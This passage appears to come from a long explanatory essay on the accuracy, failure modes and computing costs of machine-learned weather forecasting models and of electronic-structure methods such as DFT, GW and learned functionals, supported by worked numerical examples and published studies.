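Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Normally the 24-hour network moves the forecast forward a day at a time and the others fill in the hours between. When each network ran alone, forecasts with the 24-hour step stayed useful for 9.3 days and forecasts with the 1-hour step for only 2.0 days. With the 1-hour step, small differences grew quickly and spread from small weather features to large ones, as they do in ICON.

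Part of that fall may occur simply because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, and every run adds an error. The network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, which the researchers call a warning sign. The Lorenz 96 experiments are better evidence, because networks trained without the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

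Coarse-graining also explains why learned models can reconstruct earlier weather from later weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on ERA5 data in reverse time order, and it gave useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the matching forward model. For a real physical system this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states. Suppose two cups of coffee start at 90°C and 80°C in the same room, and each loses 3 percent of its remaining difference from room temperature every minute. After three hours they are within 0.05 degrees of each other, so a measurement error of 0.05 degrees becomes an error of more than 10 degrees in the calculated starting temperature. The physical equations for Lorenz 96 fail in this way when run backwards, and so did the networks trained on complete data. Networks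 trained on coarse data had learned a smoother system, which loses less information about its past.

### Weather outside the training data

A model that learns from the past may fail when something unprecedented happens. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet after removing all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from its data, then tested it on 20 real Category 5 storms. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with the same amount of ordinary weather removed.

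All versions forecast everyday weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not predict one. Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day, and versions trained on strong storms predicted the intensification about a day late. The version trained without them predicted that Lee would first weaken and then reach about Category 3. Nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. Its training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, but those storms work differently and didn't help.

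Versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the western Pacific alone, the network used what it had learned elsewhere, and for 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms it did about as well as the version trained on everything. An event that is new only to one region is a smaller problem for the network than a kind of event it has never seen anywhere.

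The evidence on record-breaking weather at particular places is more disputed. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared learned models with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on record heat, cold and wind, and concluded that physics-based models were better. Zhang then contributed to a re-examination, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking depends on the scoring method. If researchers score only the occasions when a record was broken, the physics-based model tends to win. But that method doesn't penalise false alarms, so forecasting a record every day would score well. With scores that also count false alarms, the learned models generally come out ahead, because they raised fewer false alarms than the physics-based model, although they missed more records.

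Those models miss records because developers trained them to minimise squared error. If a town is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so the models will tend to forecast that. If the town's record is 40°C, they won't forecast a new one. Probabilistic models avoid the problem because they can show both outcomes.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares learned ensembles with a physics-based one. It tests two operational learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The ECMWF ensemble was tested both raw and after a standard statistical correction for its known biases.

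| Forecast | Improvement over the raw ECMWF ensemble at 3 days, all temperatures | The same, for whether a heat record would fall | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models beat both versions of the physics-based ensemble on the overall scores, and weather station observations confirmed the result. In the last column, however, the statistical correction alone removed most of the physics-based model's disadvantage. The study covers only heat in a single year. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports a similar result from 178 storms: two operational learned models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by more near cyclones than they did worldwide.

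These results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network's global training data probably includes comparable heat. Good scores on local records therefore don't show that a learned model could predict a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

### The gain in days

Evaluations of learned models usually report improvements as percentages, which can be roughly converted into days. WeatherNext 2's temperature forecasts scored 25 percent better than the raw ECMWF ensemble at three days, on a measure that rises with the size of the errors. If errors double every two to four days, as Lorenz estimated for large weather systems, a forecast with 25 percent less error is ahead by 0.8 to 1.7 days. Most weather services correct their forecasts statistically before issuing them, and against the corrected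 ensemble the advantage is about 13 percent, or 0.4 to 0.8 days.

This is only an estimate, because errors in temperature near the ground grow less regularly than errors in large weather systems, but it gives the right scale. The advantage also shrinks at longer lead times. For heat extremes, it fell from about 30 percent at 12 hours to between 14 and 18 percent at five days, so there is no sign in these results that learned models are pushing back the two-week limit. They are useful in practice because they improve forecasts within the existing range and need only a small fraction of the computation.

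### What the learned models relied on

Few scientific fields could repeat this success quickly, because few have comparable data. The weather record for 1979 to 2015 contains about 54,000 estimates of conditions over the entire globe, one every six hours. Governments paid for the satellites, balloons and weather stations that supplied the measurements, and physicists spent decades building the models that combined them. Most learned models still depend on that system every day. Wessel and colleagues note that these models usually take their starting state from physics-based software, although the first models that forecast directly from observations are emerging.

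The other ingredient, leaving out detail, does not help someone who needs that detail, such as the exact position of a thunderstorm next Tuesday. It may also cause trouble when a researcher wants to change the system instead of watching it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to idealised learned models with missing variables that failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside influence. Such an influence might be extra carbon dioxide in climate science, or a new drug or a higher temperature in a laboratory, and predicting the response is usually the purpose of the research. A learned model can forecast an undisturbed system accurately and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Researchers can find out by comparing its predictions with cases in which someone made the change and measured the result.

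## What does it cost to run many simulations instead of one?

A single forecast of a chaotic system doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong, so forecasters run many simulations, called an ensemble, and count how many produce a given outcome. If a storm hits a city in 15 of 50 simulations, they estimate its probability at about 30 percent. Engineers use the same method when the uncertainty is about a product. If a factory's steel brackets vary in thickness, an engineer can simulate the same load on many slightly different brackets and count how many break.

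With learned models, each weather simulation takes much less computation. But estimating a small probability still takes thousands of simulations, and running more of them can't correct an error they all share.

### What the spread means

The spread of an ensemble should roughly match the forecaster's uncertainty. In weather forecasting, that uncertainty comes from both the measured starting state and the model. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) varied both. They made 29 slightly different models by training the same neural network from different random parameters, then ran each model from several versions of the starting weather.

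Adding random noise to the starting weather produces too little spread among the forecasts, because most random changes hardly grow. Mahesh and colleagues instead ran a model from two slightly different states, shrank the difference between the results to a small size, added it to the weather and repeated the process. The fastest-growing differences soon dominate, and these are the most likely to spoil a forecast.

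To check an ensemble, forecasters compare its spread (the standard deviation of its members) with the typical error of its mean, using many past forecasts. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. A ratio of 0.5 means the forecasts are overconfident. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a ratio near 1 as necessary for a trustworthy ensemble. It is not sufficient, because an ensemble made of past years' weather for the same date would also have a ratio near 1 but would predict nothing specific to this year.

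### How many runs a probability needs

Suppose that an event has probability *p* and that a forecaster runs *N* independent simulations. The fraction in which the event occurs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error *r*, and solving for *N* gives

*N* = (1 − *p*)/(*p* *r*²)

Estimating a 50 percent probability to within a tenth of its value takes 100 runs. Estimating a 1 percent probability with the same relative precision takes 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900 runs, and the estimate still falls between 0.9 and 1.1 percent only about two times in three. The error shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. An engineer who wanted to show that one bracket in a million breaks would need about 100 million runs, which would take one computer 190 years at a minute per run.

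An event with a 1 percent probability has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in any of 50 simulations. But 50 simulations are enough for many other purposes. If their temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the sampling error in the average is only about 0.3 degrees. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, compared ensembles of 58 and 7,424 simulations and found that the larger one improved scores covering the whole range of outcomes by less than about 5 percent.

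The larger ensemble captures more extreme outcomes. For temperature averaged over the world's land, the most unusual of 50 members lies about two standard deviations from the ensemble's average. An ensemble needs about 7,000 members to include one that is four standard deviations away, and around a million to include one that is five away.

### What each run costs

Halving the horizontal spacing of the cells in a physics-based weather model doubles their number in each horizontal direction, quadrupling the total. The time step usually has to halve too, because the calculation becomes inaccurate or unstable if air crosses too many cells in one step. The model therefore needs eight times as much computation, or sixteen times as much if the modellers also double the number of vertical layers. ECMWF reports an eightfold increase from refining its ensemble from 18 to 9 kilometres in 2023.

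ECMWF now runs 51 members with 9-kilometre cells and 137 layers four times a day, according to its *Medium Range Ensemble*. *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* reports that one 15-day member takes about an hour on 96 processors, and *Sonny-ENS* (2026) still lists that figure. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) gives 46 minutes on 64 nodes of 128 cores each. Assuming two processors per node, both timings come to about 48 node-hours.

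ECMWF (2023) lists 7,680 nodes in its supercomputer. If the work divided perfectly among them and the machine did nothing else, a single 15-day ensemble forecast would take this long:

| Model | 51 members | 9,900 members |
|---|---|---|
| 9-kilometre cells | 19 minutes | 2.6 days |
| 4.5-kilometre cells | 2.6 hours | 21 days |
| 4.5-kilometre cells, twice as many layers | 5.1 hours | 41 days |

A forecaster who wanted both the finer grid and a good estimate of a 1 percent risk would receive the 15-day forecast after 21 days. More computers would shorten the wait for the extra members, because members run independently. But a finer grid also makes each member slower, because it requires more time steps and each step needs the result of the one before. Twice as many steps take about twice as long, even if extra processors handle all the extra cells.

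In climate modelling, extra computation has brought modest gains in accuracy. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, scored 159 climate models from five generations and found that error fell by about 13.5 percent for each doubling of computation. At that rate, halving the latest generation's error would take 4.8 doublings, or about 28 times the computation. It may take even more, since the past gains also came from better physics. The gains were also uneven between the first generation and the latest, with errors in sea-level air pressure falling 3.5-fold but errors in precipitation falling by only 7 percent.

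### How much learned models save

Google DeepMind's learned ensemble model GenCast makes each time step of a forecast by starting from random noise and repeatedly refining it into a weather map. Different noise gives a different forecast, called a member of the ensemble. *GenCast* (2023) reports that one 15-day member takes about 8 minutes to generate on one of Google's own AI chips.

Newer models avoid the repeated refinement. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) describes Astra, a weather model (unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name) that runs its network once per step. On the same graphics processor (GPU), a 15-day ensemble member took 37.5 minutes with GenCast and 36 seconds with Astra. The two were about equally accurate, and Astra scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98 percent of the tested combinations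 of weather variable and lead time.

| Ensemble | Cell size | Members | Cost of a 15-day forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 9 km | 51 | 1 hour per member on 96 processors | Alexe and colleagues |
| GenCast | 28 km | 50 | 37.5 minutes per member on one GPU | Choi and Hong |
| Astra | 28 km | 50 | 34 minutes for all members on one consumer GPU | Choi and Hong |
| Huge Ensembles | 28 km | 7,424 | 45 minutes for all members on 256 GPUs | Mahesh and colleagues |

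ECMWF (2025) said that its learned ensemble, when it entered daily use, used about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based one. Part of that saving comes from larger cells. The learned ensemble had 31-kilometre cells, and by the eightfold rule a physics-based model that coarse would use about a forty-first of the energy of one with 9-kilometre cells. That leaves a factor of about 24 for the neural network itself. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that, at equal resolution, the learned ensemble of the American weather agency NOAA needs about 9 percent of the computing resources of its physics-based ensemble, a saving of a factor of about 11.

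Training a learned model also uses energy. Colfescu and colleagues cite an estimate that a physics-based model uses between 21 and 1,273 times as much energy as learned models over a year of forecasting, with training included. The range is wide partly because researchers have to estimate the energy used to make a forecast from run times and hardware specifications. Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of it for any weather model.

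Mahesh and colleagues used the computing time they saved to run far more ensemble members. They ran each of their 29 networks from 256 starting states, making 7,424 forecasts starting on each day of June, July and August 2023. The whole summer's forecasts took 256 GPUs about three days. At the timings above, the same number of forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based model would have occupied the centre's entire supercomputer for about six months, although that model's grid is three times finer. Training the 29 networks took more than six times as many GPU-hours as making the forecasts.

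Storage was a harder problem. The output filled 2 petabytes even though the team kept only 12 variables, and saving every variable would have taken about 25 petabytes. The team suggests sharing the trained networks and random seeds instead of the output, so others can recreate the ensemble members they need.

The extra members captured more extremes. Risser and colleagues found that 5.8 percent of the heat extremes observed that summer fell outside the range forecast ten days ahead by ECMWF's 50 perturbed members, compared with 0.6 percent for the huge ensemble. They also tried a method that needs less computing, fitting a statistical curve to the hottest temperatures in the small ensemble and extending it to rarer ones. Over 30 percent of the world's land, the huge ensemble's extremes were hotter than the extended curve allowed. This could mean that the curve underestimates extremes or that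 the neural networks exaggerate them, and observations can't easily show which, because each summer provides only one observed outcome.

### Methods that need fewer runs

Most members of an ordinary ensemble are wasted on someone who only wants to study extremes. Rare-event sampling concentrates the computation on members that are heading towards one. Suppose that a heatwave has a probability of one in 10,000, and that its build-up has four stages, each reached by a tenth of the runs that reached the stage before. The researcher runs *N* simulations to the first stage, ends those that don't reach it, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that do. After four rounds, the estimated probability is the product of the four fractions. If the rounds are independent, their squared relative errors add up:

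*r*² ≈ 4 × (1 − 0.1)/(0.1*N*) = 36/*N*

A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes 3,600 partial runs per stage, or 14,400 in total. Counting heatwaves in an ordinary ensemble would take about a million full runs to reach the same error.

It is hard to tell which runs are heading towards a heatwave. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025) uses a learned model for this, trained on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. The learned model's quick forecasts were used to decide which PlaSim runs to copy and which to end, so once-in-a-millennium heatwaves could be studied with about a hundredth of the usual computation. The method corrects for the copying by giving each copy only part of the original run's weight in the final count, so poor forecasts make the estimate noisier but don't systematically bias it. The method works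 best when an event builds up gradually. It would help little with sudden events, such as a bracket snapping because of a hidden flaw.

Some researchers want examples of extreme events more than estimates of their probability. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses ensemble boosting, which takes one simulated extreme and reruns the climate model from slightly altered earlier states to produce many similar extremes. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) uses a learned model to generate 1,000 possible weather histories that all end in a chosen extreme. Neither collection directly shows how often such events occur, because the researchers selected the starting or final state for being extreme.

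Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces the cost of an average by doing most of the work on a coarse grid. It relies on the identity

average(fine) = average(coarse) + average(fine − coarse)

The researcher estimates the first term from many coarse runs and the second from a few pairs, each with a fine and a coarse run started from the same state. Suppose a fine run takes 8 units of computing time and a coarse run takes 1, temperatures vary between runs by 2 degrees, and the researcher wants the average to within 0.1 degrees. Using fine runs alone would take 400 runs, or 3,200 units. If the difference within a pair varies by only 0.4 degrees, 640 coarse runs and 43 pairs give the same precision in 1,027 units.

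Chaos can remove this advantage. Once the two runs in a pair have diverged completely, their difference varies by about 2.8 degrees, more than the temperatures themselves do, and the best combination of coarse runs and pairs requires about 11,000 units. The basic method therefore works better for the early days of a weather forecast than for the later ones. It works better still for many engineering problems, such as heat flow through a wall whose material varies, because a slightly different grid changes the answer only slightly.

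### Errors that more members do not fix

If a model has a bias *b*, meaning that its forecasts are wrong by *b* on average, and its members have a standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the ensemble's average is

*b*² + σ²/*N*

Adding ensemble members shrinks only the second term, the sampling error. Suppose that temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that the true probability of exceeding a dangerous temperature is 1 percent. A model that runs 1 degree too cool would put that probability at about 0.24 percent. Running a million members would make this estimate very precise, but it would still be about 0.24 percent.

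Too little spread has a similar effect. Astra's ratio of spread to error, averaged over eight weather variables, was 0.90 after one day but rose to 1.00 by day 15. An otherwise perfect ensemble with 10 percent too little spread gives a 1 percent event a probability of about 0.5 percent. The missing butterfly effect in learned models could reduce spread, but the spread in large weather systems grew realistically in the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

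The huge ensemble's remaining misses suggest that it has some of these problems. If the real weather were just another member, it would fall outside the range of 50 members about 3.9 percent of the time, which is not far below the observed 5.8 percent. It would fall outside the range of 7,424 members about 0.03 percent of the time, but the observed rate is 0.6 percent, about 20 times as high. Part of that gap is probably because Risser and colleagues looked at extremes in an exceptionally hot summer, which even a perfect ensemble would miss more often. It may also be because all 29 networks lack direct information about the land surface, including soil moisture, and dry soil can intensify a heatwave.

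All 29 networks also learned from the same weather record. Sun and colleagues' experiment with strong cyclones suggests that if the record contains nothing like a certain kind of storm, a million-member ensemble may not contain one either.

Combining different kinds of models helps when their errors differ. Wang and colleagues report that NOAA's 62-member hybrid ensemble, half physics-based and half learned, forecasts most variables better than either half alone, but predicts hurricane intensity less well than the physics-based half.

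Another remedy is to correct the model with measurements. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, studied a learned climate model that can generate thousands of simulated years with little computation but inherited errors in heavy rainfall from the physics-based model it was trained on. They treated a more detailed climate model as the real world and briefly retrained the learned model on the detailed model's historical period. This corrected heavy rainfall both in that period and in a much warmer climate that was absent from the learned model's training data. When they repeated the procedure with a reanalysis for 1950 to 2015, the results suggested that rare extreme rainfall may increase more with warming than most climate models project. Testing that projection directly will take decades of rainfall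 measurements.

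## Which systems are too expensive to compute even without chaos?

Nobody can calculate caffeine's lowest energy exactly, even though the problem isn't chaotic. The difficulty comes from the electrons, whose behaviour determines how strong a material is, whether it conducts electricity and how it reacts. How far simulation can replace experiments in chemistry and materials science depends largely on how well researchers can approximate that behaviour.

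### The size of a quantum state

In quantum mechanics, electrons have no definite positions. A molecule's wavefunction assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of its electrons, and the amplitude determines how likely that arrangement is. Caffeine has 102 electrons, so describing just one arrangement takes 306 numbers, three coordinates for each electron.

Imagine a coarse grid around the molecule, with 10 points in each direction and 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 amplitudes, one for each point. Two electrons need an amplitude for every pair of positions, which makes a million. *N* electrons need

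1,000^*N* = 10^(3*N*)

Describing the ten electrons of a water molecule takes 10³⁰ amplitudes, and describing those of caffeine takes 10³⁰⁶. Many of these amplitudes repeat because electrons are identical, but storing each one only once still leaves about 10¹⁴² for caffeine, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Electrons repel each other, so the position of one affects where the others are likely to be. If they didn't affect each other, 102 separate lists of 1,000 numbers would be enough.

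In most ordinary molecules, nearly all the amplitudes are tiny, and the best practical methods take advantage of this. The usual choice, coupled cluster, starts from independent electrons and adds corrections for two or three of them moving together. The computing time for its standard version grows as *N*⁷, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. This is feasible for small molecules but not for most materials.

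### What DFT gives up

DFT replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point. On the coarse grid that is 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Physicists proved in 1964 that the density alone determines the lowest energy, which DFT splits into four parts:

*E* = *T* + *V* + *J* + *E*xc

*T* is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that don't interact but have the same density as the real ones. *V* is the energy from the electrons' attraction to the atomic nuclei, and *J* is the energy from ordinary electrical repulsion within the cloud of charge. The exchange-correlation energy, *E*xc, covers everything else, including the effect of electrons' tendency to stay apart. An exact formula for *E*xc exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so researchers choose among hundreds of approximations, called functionals.

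The simplest functionals calculate the energy at each point from the density there and how steeply it changes. With these, the computing time for DFT grows as *N*³. They are inaccurate partly because electrons some distance apart also affect each other. Hybrid functionals include some of that effect by calculating an extra energy for pairs of electrons across the whole molecule, which raises the scaling to *N*⁴. More elaborate functionals scale as *N*⁵ or worse.

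Reliable predictions of chemical reactions typically require errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), according to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Small errors matter because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the height of its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold. On a standard set of 76 barriers, the simple functional revPBE has an average error of 7.8 kcal/mol, enough to change the predicted speed by a factor of half a million. The best hybrid functional in the same comparison averages 1.2 kcal/mol, or a factor of eight.

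DFT can still rank candidates because its errors often partly cancel when a chemist compares similar reactions, but its absolute predictions are less reliable. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of functional can change the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis on a catalyst by up to a factor of 100.

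### The price of a better band gap

A semiconductor's band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely and carry current. It determines the colour of an LED and which wavelengths of sunlight a solar cell can absorb. The simplest functional, the local density approximation (LDA), underestimates band gaps by about half. A more accurate method called GW accounts for how other electrons rearrange around each electron and partly offset its charge.

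The table is a simplified illustration from 2023. It assumes that computing time is proportional to *N*³ for LDA and *N*⁴ for GW, with the same constant of proportionality, and that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Researchers need large calculations like these. A perfect silicon crystal repeats every two atoms, so a calculation has to include only eight outer electrons. But someone studying how one phosphorus atom changes the silicon around it might simulate 250 atoms, which have about 1,000 outer electrons.

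The extra time doesn't guarantee an answer within 1 percent. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, set out to test GW on 472 materials with measured band gaps. They had to leave out materials with many atoms in the repeating unit because those calculations needed too much computing time. For their most accurate version, they attempted only the 171 materials with six atoms or fewer, and finished 101. Together, the calculations took several million processor-hours.

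On the 94 materials for which every method gave a result, the most accurate GW version had an average error of 0.30 electronvolts (eV), compared with 0.58 eV for the best DFT functional tested. The typical GW error was between 20 and 30 percent, although materials with very small gaps inflate that figure. The calculated gap for diamond was 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. The calculation ignored atomic vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and another approximation made the gap too small by a similar amount.

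The more accurate method would still save experiments. Suppose a solar-cell designer needs a band gap within 0.25 eV of 1.35 eV and makes only materials with a calculated gap of exactly 1.35 eV. In Großmann and colleagues' comparison, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.68 eV for the best DFT functional and 0.45 eV for the best GW version. If the errors follow a bell curve, the designer corrects for the average bias, and gaps in this range are equally common, about 29 percent of the materials chosen with DFT would be suitable, compared with 42 percent of those chosen with GW. Finding one suitable material would take about 3.5 attempts on average with DFT and 2.4 with GW.

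The calculations can also reveal bad measurements. For beryllium selenide, GW gave a gap of 3.98 eV, while the value in the test set was 5.5 eV. Großmann and colleagues point to a later experiment that found 3.8 eV, and argue that the 5.5 eV value came from measuring a different, larger gap in the same material. They also doubt a published value of 4.8 eV for barium oxide, because the sample's surface may have been contaminated and two older experiments agree with the calculated 4.07 eV.

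*Precision benchmarks for solids* (2024) notes that GW algorithms with scaling lower than *N*⁴ are appearing rapidly. If the running time of one of them grew as *N*³ and it still took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, 1,000 electrons would take 69 days instead of 1.9 years. That would make calculations on larger materials practical, but they would still rely on the approximations in GW itself.

### Copying DFT cheaply

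Learned interatomic potentials are neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one without modelling the electrons. Most of them use only each atom's neighbours, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten times as long. With DFT, whose computing time grows as the cube of the number of atoms, it would take a thousand times as long. Researchers can therefore use learned potentials to simulate thousands of atoms as a material melts or as atoms diffuse through a crystal.

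Since DFT supplies most of the training data, the potentials reproduce its errors. If a functional makes a crystal 3 percent too small, a potential that matches the functional perfectly will too. Luise and colleagues make the same point about all faster models trained on DFT. The potentials also add errors of their own. *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) examines how these errors differ between squeezed and stretched materials, and cites earlier work on "systematic softening", a tendency for potentials to underestimate how strongly a material resists deformation.

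One remedy is to calibrate potentials on experimental measurements. *Errors that matter* (2026) presents potentials calibrated this way, which also estimate their own uncertainty. They can be more accurate than the DFT calculations they were trained on, but this requires doing the experiments first.

### Learning a better functional

A learned functional keeps the rest of DFT and replaces only the formula for *E*xc with a neural network. Microsoft's Skala is the most prominent example. Luise and colleagues trained version 1.1 on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had calculated with computationally demanding wavefunction methods for small molecules. The network has only 385,217 parameters. It takes the same inputs as a fairly simple functional, then passes information between the grid points around each atom. This roughly halved the error compared with a network that treated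 every point separately.

The amount of computation still grows as *N*³. On a graphics processor, Skala's part of the calculation takes at most 30 percent longer than that of a comparable conventional functional, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. The figures for the solids in the table come from *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026).

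| Test of Skala 1.1 | Average error | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 kinds of molecular problem (weighted) | 2.8 kcal/mol | 3.2 for the best hybrid tested | Luise and colleagues |
| Energy to split 183 ordinary molecules into atoms | 0.9 kcal/mol | 1 is the usual target | Luise and colleagues |
| The same for 17 harder molecules | About 4.6 kcal/mol | 1 is the usual target | Calculated from Luise and colleagues |
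| Band gaps of 15 solids | 0.43 eV | 1.18 for PBE, a common simple functional; 0.40 for the best hybrid | Pototschnig and colleagues |
| Width of the repeating unit in 10 solids | 0.07 ångströms, or about 1.5% | All ten came out too small | Pototschnig and colleagues |

The 17 harder molecules are strongly correlated, so no single arrangement of electrons in orbitals describes them even roughly. Skala had no training data for them, because the wavefunction methods that produced its other data are unreliable for such molecules and better methods require far more computation. The functional is therefore least accurate for the molecules that are hardest to simulate by other methods.

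Skala also had no training data on solids. It predicted the energies of 13 forms of ice very well, with an average error of about 0.3 kcal/mol. But it predicted a lithium chloride crystal that was 3 percent too narrow, and so 9 percent too small in volume. Accuracy also depends on other parts of the calculation. When Pototschnig and colleagues used a smaller set of mathematical functions to describe the electrons, the average error for ice rose to about 5 kcal/mol.

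A learned functional that predicts energies accurately can still get other properties wrong. Abdallah and colleagues found that Skala predicts the oxygen molecule's bond energy accurately but overestimates its vibrational frequency by 9 percent. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) notes that calculations with DM21, an earlier learned functional, often failed to converge at all for molecules containing transition metals such as iron.

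Abdallah and colleagues built their own functional, CIDER26SS, to describe both molecules and metals. They used only 2,670 training examples and built in more of the known physics. Their main test was carbon monoxide on platinum, a long-standing problem for DFT. Experiments show that the molecule sits on top of a single platinum atom, but standard functionals place it in the hollow between three. CIDER26SS predicted the correct site and a binding energy of 1.23 eV, within the measured range of 1.20 to 1.28 eV. A version trained without any data on solid platinum or its surface also predicted the correct site, with a binding energy of 1.22 eV, so the functional had learned something general about metals.

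The same functional failed on nickel oxide. It predicted that forming the compound from nickel and oxygen releases 1.54 eV, but the measured value is 2.48 eV. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the lack of insulators and semiconductors in the training data caused the error. If so, more data would help, but the reference calculations also contain errors. Those they used for molecules on metal surfaces differ from experiments by about 0.2 eV on average, or nearly 5 kcal/mol.

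Learned functionals have changed the trade-off between computing time and accuracy, at least for ordinary molecules, and chemists are beginning to use them in everyday work. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that Skala now runs in CP2K, a widely used simulation program, and that developers are adding it to four others. The field still needs models that transfer reliably to materials unlike their training data, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025).

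### Would a quantum computer help?

A quantum computer avoids the storage problem by using one quantum system to represent another. Its basic units, qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1, so a state of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes. In a simple scheme, each qubit represents one state that an electron could occupy. A molecule with 200 such states needs 200 qubits for its wavefunction, plus some more for the calculation, whereas an ordinary computer might have to store up to 2²⁰⁰ numbers.

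Nobody can read out all those amplitudes, but a quantum computer can estimate the energy efficiently, though only if it starts from a state that sufficiently resembles the molecule's lowest-energy state. Finding such a state may be hard for the strongly correlated molecules that DFT handles worst. Qubits also make frequent errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable one.

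Quantum computers do not yet seem to be a practical source of chemistry data. The reference energies behind Skala and CIDER26SS came from ordinary computers, and the methods Pototschnig and colleagues propose for getting better data on solids also run on them.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that no AI, however clever, could find a shortcut for every system, because many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step.

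Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Suppose the rule turns a cell black if it or either of its neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, the black stretch is 2*t* + 1 cells wide after *t* steps, so anyone can work out the millionth step without computing the earlier ones. Under rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour turns black if it or its right neighbour is black, while a cell with a black left neighbour turns black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell's colours at successive steps begin black, black, white, black, black and continue without any obvious pattern.

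To see whether AI could find shortcuts, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. Given the first half of each pattern, the network had to predict the rest. It predicted simple behaviour well, but its predictions of complicated behaviour were only vaguely right. This is weak evidence for irreducibility, since a larger network or a different design might have found more regularities. Wolfram's general principle, that most systems with complicated behaviour perform computations as sophisticated as any computer's, is a conjecture.

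Irreducibility also wouldn't always make an experiment necessary. A laptop can run a million steps of rule 30 on a narrow row of cells in moments, so the lack of a shortcut hardly matters. It matters more when each step takes a lot of computation, as it does for electrons. In those cases, an experiment may be faster than a simulation. In an afternoon, a chemist can measure how much heat caffeine gives off when it burns, without having to store any quantum amplitudes.

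Wolfram accepts that even irreducible systems contain "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that researchers can predict with little computation. The average temperature of a gas is one example, although the path of each molecule is not. Researchers rarely need every detail of a system, so irreducibility mainly matters when the property they want lies outside these pockets.

### What the hardness theorems prove

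Computer scientists have proved that finding the lowest energy of many interacting quantum particles is at least as hard as any problem in a class called QMA. QMA contains the problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly if given the right quantum state as evidence. A fast general method for finding lowest energies would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that even a quantum computer could do that.

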